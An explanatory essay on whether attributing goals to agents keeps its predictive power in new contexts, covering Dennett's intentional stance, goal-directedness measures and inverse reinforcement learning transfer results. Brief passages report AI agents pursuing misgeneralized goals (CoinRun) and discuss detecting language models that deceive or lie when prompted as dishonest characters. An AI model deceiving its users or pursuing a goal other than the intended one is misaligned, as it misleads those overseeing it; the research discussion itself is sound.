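# Does goal attribution lose predictive power as an agent's behavioral context widens?

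## What is goal attribution, and how can its predictive power be measured?

Goal attribution is the practice of explaining or predicting what an agent does by describing it as pursuing some objective. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, a cognitive psychology paper, opens with a woman walking down the street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker might guess that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just finished an errand the onlooker didn't know about, such as posting a letter, and is hurrying to the next one. These guesses lead to predictions about what she will do next. She will probably be back in ten minutes if she left her keys at home, but she has no reason to return to this spot if she has posted her letter.

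Goal attribution appeals to people who have to predict an agent's behavior in situations where no one has observed it. Economists use preferences inferred from past purchases to forecast demand among new customers. AI researchers infer a system's apparent goal from tests before release and hope that it will also predict what the system does after release. Both groups assume that an inferred goal will still predict behavior when the context changes. Here, "context" means the agent's options, the consequences of its actions, the information it has, and the task it has been set. A sceptic might claim that goal-based predictions become less accurate in wider contexts, or that they stop being better than predictions made without any goal, and either claim can be true without the other.

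A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives the very simple example of a thermostat, whose policy chooses heating or cooling based on the gap between the current temperature and the setting. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action and represents the agent's goal. A chess program, for example, might get 1 for checkmate and 0 for everything else. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Doubling all the numbers doesn't change the agent's preferences. A world model is the agent's internal representation of how its actions lead to outcomes. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) treats it as a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

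An observer can predict an agent's behavior directly from its policy, which lists what the agent does. To predict behavior from a goal, the observer also needs a world model and some assumption about how the agent decides.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared three strategies for predicting a system's behavior. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The design stance assumes that the system will do what its maker built it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

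Dennett illustrates the intentional stance with a telephone call. An eavesdropper hears a woman say that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. The eavesdropper predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian physicist who tracked every particle could make the same prediction, but only after computing each turn and near-collision on the way. The eavesdropper, who takes the intentional stance, needs only a few sentences of conversation. Dennett concedes that predictions made this way are coarse. They may well include which side a politician will take, but not the politician's exact words.

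Dennett holds that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the intentional stance more modestly, as a useful strategy that implies nothing about the system's real nature. Goal attribution can be used to forecast behavior under either interpretation.

Accurate prediction is not quite enough to justify attributing a goal. Dennett imagines someone crediting a lectern with the belief that it stands at the center of the civilized world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because everybody already knew that. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* requires that explanations involving goals predict an agent's actions better than other explanations do.

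*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. The method models how agents pursuing a candidate goal would behave at every level of competence, picks the level that best fits the observed behavior, and subtracts a blind guess's score from that model's score. Each score is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what the agent actually did, so zero is perfect and lower is worse. In the paper's example, cheese is equally often to a mouse's left or right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best cheese-seeking model scores −0.50 and a coin flip scores −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

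A coin flip is a weak baseline, though. A table recording only that this mouse goes to the cheese's side four times in five would also average −0.50, so attributing a goal to the mouse predicts no better than the table. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that with enough observations of each situation, a simple lookup table comes close to the best accuracy any rule could reach from the same inputs. Goal attribution can therefore beat a good record of past behavior only where observations are few, as with the telephone call, or where the situation is new and missing from the record.

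### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that scores of this kind measure a property of the agent. In one of their technical cases, a grid contains no cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks just like one that seeks cheese as well as it can. MacDermott and colleagues prove that any goal the agent cannot affect scores zero, which covers this case. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that what counts as affecting a goal depends on how the modeler sets up the problem, but they also say such technical difficulties could easily be addressed.

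Their more serious argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or just an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Someone can always add another condition to the description, and the behavior seen so far will often fit both versions. Other agents make the problem harder. When two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, so a model of one has to include a model of the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

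Rajcic and Søgaard do not expect to identify a system's goals by examining its internals either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the classifier's own limitations could explain the result, as they acknowledge, and sorting synthetic data points differs from pursuing a goal. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the formal model that someone has chosen for it.

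An interpretationist, who holds with Dennett that to have a goal is to be well interpreted as having it, can accept much of this. Dennett wrote that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective". If two interpretations predict equally well, that is also a fact about the agent. He expected such ties to be rare for complex agents. A simple thermostat could as easily be controlling the water level in a tank as the heat in a room. Each addition to it, such as eyes, a knowledge of geography or the job of buying its own fuel, leaves fewer things it could be doing other than heating a room.

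Varying the context also changes the problem of fine description. Rajcic and Søgaard ask, among other things, whether the mouse would go for cheese in another grid, which anyone can test by moving the mouse to one. A forecaster needs to choose between two descriptions of a goal only if they lead to different predictions, and in that case one of them will predict better in some wider context.

The argument does still show that a score depends on the agent, the list of candidate goals, the set of variables and the range of situations together. MacDermott and colleagues accept this. They point out that if a goal may refer to the agent's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because "doing exactly what it does" counts as a goal. A useful test has to rule out such goals in advance. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to these measures as practical tools, as long as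 users are open about their assumptions.

### From familiar settings to new ones

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a difficulty that matters more for forecasting. He was responding to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay for readers interested in AI safety. Even if a goal predicts an AI system's behavior in every situation observed so far, Dennett's definition gives no reason to expect the goal to predict its behavior in situations that nobody has observed. The arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe concern these unobserved situations.

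Shah's earlier essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One searches through the possible continuations and picks the best move, while the other looks up each position in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. An observer who had seen only the normal game could have predicted both programs equally well by assuming they were trying to win. Shah concludes that describing an agent as having a goal can mean either that the observer knows too little to have a better model, or that the goal accurately predicts the agent's behavior in new situations. Only the second meaning justifies any confidence about what the agent will do next.

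One reply is to define goals more strictly, so that an agent has a goal only if the goal also predicts its behavior in new situations. Shah accepted this definition, and it is reasonable, but an observer still needs a reason to think that a particular agent meets it. That reason has to come from how the agent works, how it was trained, or how well such predictions have held up before.

It also matters what is new about the situation. Four kinds of change are worth separating.

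The agent may have new options. For example, a diner who has always chosen fish over chicken may find lamb on the menu. An observer can't predict from that preference whether the diner will choose lamb, but might be able to after inferring something more general, such as a liking for light meals.

The same actions may have new consequences, as in reversed tic-tac-toe. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and heading left 30%. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, the figures swap. Someone predicting from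 the mouse's goal would now expect it to head left, while someone predicting from its habit would still expect it to head right. The goal-based prediction holds only if the mouse knows about the change, as Kenton and colleagues state. A thermostat is not an agent under this definition, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had converted to cool the room.

New information can change behavior even when options and consequences stay the same. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be deceiving its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. To tell which, they suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on regardless, it is probably acting from habit.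 The same test is harder to interpret with language models, because the wording of a prompt can apparently change what a model believes as well as what it says.

Finally, the choice may come up in a different task. A language model that tells the truth as an assistant may lie when a prompt casts it as a dishonest character. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether this shows an intent to deceive or only obedience to the prompt. An AI agent deployed across an economy will face all four kinds of change, often together, so predicting its behavior accurately under one kind is limited evidence that predictions will hold under the others.

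### Accuracy and advantage

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines most of the terms needed to compare contexts. A predictor's error on a set of observations is its average loss, which for yes-or-no predictions can be the share it gets wrong. To find the error in the original context, a researcher fits the predictor to some observations and tests it on others from the same context. To find the transfer error, the researcher fits it in one context and tests it in another.

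Transfer error alone can be misleading because some contexts are harder to predict with any method. Andrews and colleagues therefore also divide transfer error by the lowest error that any available method can reach in the new context. For a third measure, transfer deterioration, they divide it by the error that the same kind of model would make if refitted on data from the new context.

None of these shows whether attributing a goal improved the predictions. Showing that requires a baseline, which is a predictor that attributes no goal to the agent, such as the average behavior of similar agents. The goal-based predictor's advantage is how much better it predicts than the baseline in the same context. In the following invented example, both predictors have seen only the narrow context.

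| | Narrow context | Wide context |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based predictor, accuracy | 95% | 75% |
| Baseline, accuracy | 90% | 55% |
| Advantage, in percentage points | 5 | 20 |
| Share of the baseline's errors removed | 50% | 44% |

The goal-based predictor's error has risen from 5% to 25%, but its advantage over the baseline has grown from 5 points to 20 because the baseline's accuracy has fallen further. Someone choosing between the two methods therefore has more reason to use goals in the wide context than in the narrow one, though anyone who needs to be right nine times in ten can no longer rely on them. Conversely, if the goal-based predictor's accuracy fell only from 95% to 90% while the baseline stayed at 90%, it would still be accurate but would no longer have an advantage.

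The last row of the table is a warning about units. Counted as a share of the baseline's errors, the advantage falls slightly, since the goal-based predictor removes 5 errors out of 10 in the narrow context and 20 out of 45 in the wide one. Liang describes a related measure, completeness, which counts only the errors that some method could avoid:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − best achievable error)

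If no method could get below 20% error in the wide context, the goal-based predictor would eliminate 20 of the 25 percentage points of error that could be eliminated, or 80%. The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of unit. An average taken from similar agents already working in the new context is much harder to beat than an average carried over from the old one.

### Four ways for a goal-based prediction to fail

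A score can fall for several reasons, and we can't tell which from the score alone. For example, suppose an onlooker has decided that the woman in the street is walking to the station, and then she turns and runs.

She may have been on her way to a mailbox on the same road. Several goals fit what the onlooker had seen, and the onlooker picked the wrong one. More observation in the same setting does not always help, since two goals can produce identical behavior there.

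Alternatively, she may have wanted to reach the station and just noticed that she was going the wrong way. In that case, the onlooker was right about her goal but misjudged her beliefs. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on imperfect reasoning and inaccurate beliefs, gives the example of wasps that fly into a trap. Anyone who assumed that the wasps understood the trap would have to conclude that they wanted to be caught. Mistakes about an agent's beliefs can limit prediction even when its goal is known exactly.

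She may also be heading to the station but acting erratically, in which case the onlooker misjudged how she decides. Dennett advises assuming perfect rationality at first and revising downward as the evidence requires, but a few observations rarely show how far to revise, or whether the departures from rationality follow a pattern.

The remaining possibility is that she has no settled destination and changes her mind every few minutes. Better data about her beliefs or reasoning would not fix the prediction then, because there is no stable goal to find. Language models may also lack stable goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally, but they leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Behavior in games suggests that they may be, but the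 evidence is inconclusive.

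## Does a goal inferred in one environment carry over to another?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have shown mathematically how an observer can pick the wrong goal from several that fit the observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and a program learns a policy that maximizes reward. In IRL, the observer infers the reward function from the policy.

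*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses the Lucas critique to explain why forecasters need more than a copy of an agent's policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when the government changes the regulations they respond to, so a model of the old rules fails just when a policymaker needs it. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. Records of untaxed trading do not show how investors would respond to the tax, and to predict their response, an economist has to know what they want from trading.

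### From behavior to a reward function

An IRL problem contains a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities are called the dynamics of the environment. A discount factor, γ, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received one step from now is worth 0.9 now. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

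The observer first records the agent for a long time, counting how often it takes each action in each state and where each action leads. These counts give estimates of the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics. The observer then assumes a rule for how the agent decides, such as always taking the best available action. Finally, the observer searches for reward functions under which an agent following that rule would behave as this one did.

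Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes every reward function that passes this test for a perfectly rational agent. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and write a₁ for the action that the agent takes in a given state. Its policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P gives the probability of reaching each next state s′, and V is that state's value. In words, the agent's action has to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition in a few lines. The reward of the current state drops out because the agent gets it whatever it does. Values depend on rewards in turn, through V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where R lists the rewards and P₁ is the table of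 transition probabilities under the agent's own actions. Substituting this for V turns the condition into a set of linear inequalities that the rewards have to satisfy.

Suppose a thirsty animal can press one of two levers, once per trial. The left lever gives water and the right gives nothing. If the animal always presses left, and we assume this is optimal, we can infer only that water is worth at least as much to it as no water. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, so an observer who settled on that reward could predict nothing. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule to prefer rewards under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives. The rule gives a usable answer, but it is a convention that nothing in the animal's behavior supports.

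### Two levers and many goals

An agent that sometimes makes the worse choice reveals how much it prefers the better one, while a perfectly consistent agent reveals only which one it prefers. Many IRL researchers assume a softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/λ). Here Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it leads to, and λ sets how noisy the agent is. If pressing the left lever is worth 1 to an animal, pressing the right lever is worth 0, and λ is 1, the animal presses left e ÷ (e + 1) = 73% of the time. An observer who sees 73% left presses and assumes that λ is 1 can infer that pressing left is worth 1 more to the animal than pressing right.

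The observer still doesn't know why left is better. The animal may value water, with a reward of 1 for water and 0 for everything else. Or it may value pressing left, with a reward of 1 for the press and 0 for the water. Both goals lead the observer to predict 73% left presses, so watching for longer will never show which goal the animal has.

Now suppose someone swaps the wiring so that the right lever gives the water, and the animal has time to learn this. It will press left 27% of the time if it values water, but will still do so 73% of the time if it values pressing left.

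These are only two of the possibilities. Cao and colleagues prove exactly which rewards fit a given noisy policy in a given environment. Pick any number v(s) for each state. There is then exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and makes those numbers the values of the states:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π is the policy and T is the dynamics. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except v, and the policy carries no information about v. For the levers, with no discounting, the reward for pressing left equals 1 minus whatever value the observer picks for water. Each row of this table fits the original behavior perfectly.

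| Reward for water | Reward for pressing left | Left presses, original wiring | Left presses, swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | −2 | 73% | 1% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% | 95% |

In the fourth row the animal loves water and dislikes the left lever, while in the last row it dislikes water but tolerates it because it enjoys pressing left. An observer can get any prediction between 0% and 100% for the swapped wiring by choosing v.

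Cao and colleagues also count how much of the reward the policy leaves undetermined. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 unknown rewards. The five action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only four independent numbers per state, or 80 in all. That leaves 20 free numbers, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the data also don't determine the reward for any situation the agent never reaches.

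### Moving reward around in time

Part of this freedom comes from potential shaping, which Ng and two co-authors described in 1999. It assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. This adds a state's potential when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a whole run these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Rolland and colleagues describe potential shaping as raising the reward in the current period and lowering it in the next.

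If the animal values water, an observer can shape its reward by adding 1 for arriving at the water and subtracting 1 for being there. This moves the reward from the drink to the moment before it. After the swap, an observer who assigned the bonus to arriving at water will correctly predict that the animal presses the right lever, but one who assigned it to pressing left will wrongly predict that the animal keeps pressing left. The two descriptions are equivalent in the original wiring because pressing left always leads to water. This is why shaping is harmless in the 1999 result, where rewards may depend on the next state, but harmful in the setting of Cao and colleagues, where they depend only on the current state and the action.

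Shaping also produces wrong predictions when the agent's patience changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that can reach its destination directly or by way of a stop. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, and an observer adds 90 to the reward for going to the stop and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. The two changes cancel because the subtraction comes one step later and is discounted to 90. With a discount factor of 0.8, the subtraction is discounted to 80, so the detour looks 10 more valuable than it is. Larger changes to the rewards can make this error arbitrarily large. An observer who inferred the goal from a patient agent may therefore badly mispredict an impatient one with the same goal.

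### Small changes in the dynamics

Swapping the levers is a drastic change, but Skalse and Abate prove that an inferred goal can also be badly wrong after a slight change in dynamics. In their setting, a reward may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. They show that whatever values we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function gives those actions those values in the new environment, yet an observer could not tell it apart from the true reward function in the original environment. The learned reward for those actions is therefore, in their words, "essentially unconstrained" in the new environment.

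The proof solves two equations. Suppose the left lever gives water 90% of the time in the laboratory and 80% of the time in the field. The animal's true rewards are 1 for water and 0 for a dry press, so pressing left yields an average reward of 0.9 in the laboratory. An observer who proposes rewards of x for water and y for a dry press must match that average, so 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9. The proposed average in the field is 0.8x + 0.2y. With x = 6.8 and y = −52.2, the laboratory average is still 0.9, but the field average is −5 instead of 0.8. As long as the probabilities differ between the two environments, x and y can be chosen to match the laboratory average and give any field average.

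Two reward functions that produce the same behavior in one environment can produce opposite behavior in another. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and slips in the same way in the other directions. One reward function might give 1 for any step toward the right and −1 for any step toward the left. Another might give −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for steps toward the left. Under both, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. If the grid stops being slippery and all steps are straight, an agent with the first reward function goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

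These worst cases depend on implausible rewards, such as an animal getting 6.8 from water and −52.2 from a dry press. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the same laboratory data put the field average between 0.80 and 0.91, which is close to the truth. The smaller the change in dynamics, the more extreme the rewards have to be to produce a given error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if the true reward is probably simple, and the learning method looks for simple rewards, the learned reward can be close to the true one with high probability. The assumption of simplicity then supplies information that the behavioral data cannot, and a forecaster who relies on it should have some reason to believe it holds for the agent in question.

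### Watching the agent in a second environment

Swapping the wires can show how much the animal cares about pressing left and how much it cares about water. Let p be how much more the animal likes pressing left than pressing right for its own sake, and w how much more it likes water than no water. Its choices under the original wiring give p + w = 1, and its choices under the swapped wiring give p − w. If it now presses left 27% of the time, p − w = −1, so p is 0 and the animal cares only about water. If it presses left half the time, p − w = 0, so it cares about both equally.

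Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If an observer knows an agent's noisy policy under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or under two discount factors, the reward function is identifiable, meaning that it is determined up to a constant that doesn't affect behavior. Rolland and colleagues give a computable test for "sufficiently different". In an environment with n states, each set of dynamics leaves n unknowns, so two sets leave 2n. The reward for each action in each state must be the same in both environments, which gives one equation per state-action pair. The reward is identifiable exactly when these equations leave only the constant undetermined. This means that the matrix with one block of rows [I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ] for each action a must have rank 2n − 1. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations in 40 unknowns, and the rank must be 39.

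Inferring rewards that depend on an action's outcome requires more environments. Each set of dynamics gives one equation about the outcomes of a given action, so an action with ten possible outcomes requires at least ten environments with different dynamics.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify an agent's reward function when the agent cannot influence some variable in the problem. Many problems have such a variable, such as the weather for a farmer or share prices for a small investor. The investor may be happier when the market is up, but this preference never affects a choice, because the investor cannot move the market. A forecaster needs to know about it only once the investor grows large enough to move prices. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward that fits two environments yields the right policy in a third, even if the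 observer has not fully identified the reward.

All of these theorems keep the set of states and actions fixed and change what the actions lead to. They also assume that the agent has learned the new dynamics and responds to them as the observer expects. They therefore don't cover cases where the agent has new options, new information or a new task.

### Limited data

The rank test assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can badly mislead an observer who has only a finite number of demonstrations (recorded runs of the agent). In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 in one of two states. Its actions have no effect on which state comes next in one training environment, and a very slight effect in the other. The pair passes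 the rank test because a slight effect is enough. But the agent would behave almost identically if the reward had the opposite sign, so the reversed reward fits both environments nearly perfectly. In a new environment where actions matter, a policy based on the reversed reward loses about 4.81 units of value, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The rewards that an observer cannot tell apart in a given environment form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, and two environments narrow the possibilities to the region where their surfaces meet. If the surfaces cross at a wide angle, a small error in measuring the agent's behavior moves the crossing point only slightly. If they are nearly parallel, it can move a long way. The guaranteed error in a new environment is proportional to

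training error ÷ sin²(θ/2)

where θ is the relevant angle between the two environments. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times worse.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's warning, since the proof limits the size of rewards and does not let them depend on outcomes. Together, the two guarantees imply that a forecaster should infer a goal from settings that differ from each other as much as possible, or from at least one that resembles the setting to be predicted.

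The bounds are too loose to use as forecasts. For softmax agents, one factor in the two-environment bound is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With 5 actions and γ = 0.9, this factor is 5¹², or about 244 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say their constants tend to be large and describe the worst case.

They also ran a test on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one extra cell. They inferred a reward from two agents, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and varied the wind strength and the number of demonstrations, from 1,000 to 1 million. They then tried the reward in a south wind, and on a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before. The reward transferred better when the training winds were stronger. A very weak wind makes the two training environments almost the same, so the second adds little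 information.

### Earlier tests of transfer

An observer can also narrow the candidates by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. For the levers, this rules out "values pressing left" in advance. The assumption helps if it is true, but if the animal does value pressing left, the observer will attribute its choices entirely to the water and mispredict what it does after the swap.

Justin Fu and colleagues tested this assumption in 2017 with adversarial IRL. Their method trains a reward function and an agent together until a classifier can no longer tell the agent's behavior from the demonstrations. They learned rewards in a simulated maze and from a simulated four-legged robot. Then they moved the maze's wall, disabled two of the robot's legs, and trained new agents on the learned rewards. Rewards that depended only on the state carried over much better than rewards that also depended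 on the action.

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. In 2023 Lev McKinney and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons between pieces of behavior, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents often did badly. A new agent reaches situations that the original one never visited, where the learned reward is little more than a guess.

Google researchers have also used IRL successfully at a very large scale, to learn from recorded trips which routes drivers prefer in Google Maps. This is good evidence that inferred preferences can predict choices on new trips. It is weaker evidence that they would still do so if the dynamics changed, because a new trip changes the destination but not where each turn leads.

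Agents that learn from rewards face the same ambiguity as observers who infer them. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had fitted the training levels equally well. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for something other than the goal it seemed to have. Anyone who used the reward function to predict the agents' behavior in the new levels would have been wrong, even the designers who wrote it.

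### Inferred goals against copied behavior

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared IRL with methods that only copy an agent's behavior. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in sets of ten that shared a reward function but had different dynamics. Each method learned from 100 runs by a noisy agent and was then tested on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The IRL methods computed a new policy for each one from the reward they had inferred, while the copying methods, which attribute no goal to the agent, used the same policy every time.

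The table gives the reward lost in the worst of the 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions. Training environments all differed strongly from one another in the evenly varied sets, but some resembled each other in the unevenly varied sets.

| Method | Training environments | Loss, evenly varied sets | Loss, unevenly varied sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
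| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying designed for changing dynamics | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, taking each environment in turn | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | Chosen from ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for noisy agents of this kind, lost reward equals a measure of how far two patterns of behavior diverge. Lost reward therefore measures prediction as well as performance. If little reward is lost, the observer's model would act much as the real agent would.

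With a single training environment, inferring a goal through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was worse than copying behavior, in both the evenly varied and the uneven sets of environments. The inferred reward contained arbitrary parts that could not be detected in the original environment but caused mistakes when a new policy was computed from it. With several evenly varied environments, IRL had about a third less loss than the copying method designed for changing dynamics. In the uneven sets, IRL that used all ten environments in turn was hardly better than copying from one, with a loss of 19.59 against 20.01. IRL had a clear advantage there only when it chose which environments to observe.

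Villin and colleagues make that choice by estimating which parts of the reward remain uncertain and observing the agent in the environment where its behavior depends most on those parts. They expected the method to need a warm-up phase, in which it tries every environment in turn until its estimates are reliable, but in these tests it did slightly better without one.

In another version of the experiment, all ten training environments revealed the same information about the reward. All the methods, including copying, performed about equally well on those environments, so goal attribution had no real advantage in that narrow context. It gained one as the environments became more varied, provided that the observer had also inferred the goal from varied environments.

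More demonstrations cannot make up for a lack of variety in the environments where an agent is observed. Villin and colleagues prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behavior in the old ones, and more demonstrations from the old environments do not reduce it.

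In a further test, they used 100 random mazes with three goal squares of different value. Their method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal, a noisy agent wanders evenly over the squares it can reach, so an observer can learn that it has no preference among those squares, which watching only successful runs would not have shown.

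These environments are small enough to solve exactly, and the simulated agents followed the softmax rule with a noise level that the observer knew. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards in larger environments by having a language model write them as computer code and revise the code when it scores the demonstrations badly. On the ant, new agents trained with this code earned average returns of 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model, compared with 4,308 for adversarial IRL and 6,239 for agents trained on the true reward. On a simulated humanoid, adversarial IRL did better, earning 6,512 compared with 5,809 and 5,921 for agents trained with the code.

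These scores measure how well a reward trains agents on standard tasks, not whether it still works when the dynamics change. But a forecaster can read a reward written as code, see whether it rewards the water or the press, and then look for a setting where the two lead to different behavior.

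## What must an observer know besides the goal?

Suppose an observer has correctly worked out that the animal at the levers wants water and doesn't care which lever it presses. Then someone swaps the wiring. If the animal knows about the swap and is as noisy as before, it will press left 27% of the time. If it hasn't noticed the swap, it will still press left 73% of the time. If it has noticed but is now three times as noisy, perhaps because it is tired, it will press left 42% of the time. The animal has the same goal in all three cases but differs in what it believes or how it decides, both of which the IRL results above mostly took for granted.

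### One policy, several planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how the agent decides. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy the "planner", which includes all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior that the planner and the reward function produce together.

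Suppose an animal always presses whichever lever gives water, even after someone swaps the wiring. It may want water and choose the action with the highest reward. It may hate water and choose the action with the lowest reward. Or it may want nothing and have a fixed habit of pressing whichever lever gives water. In symbols, if a planner p with reward R produces a policy, so does the planner −p with reward −R, where −p treats every reward as its negative. A planner that ignores rewards and always outputs this policy also fits, with a reward of zero everywhere. Watching the agent in a second environment doesn't help here, because all three accounts predict the same behavior in every environment.

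An observer cannot reliably identify an agent's goal by choosing the simplest account of its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. The habit account, which consists of the policy plus an instruction to ignore rewards, is barely longer. A perfectly rational account is just as easy to build, by giving a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these accounts come close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express such steps briefly. They also prove that reversing the signs of the true planner and the true reward gives an account about as short as the true one.

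They also conjecture that the account most people would accept is much longer than these. One of their reasons is anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates this bias from what buyers want has to specify how large the bias is for each product.

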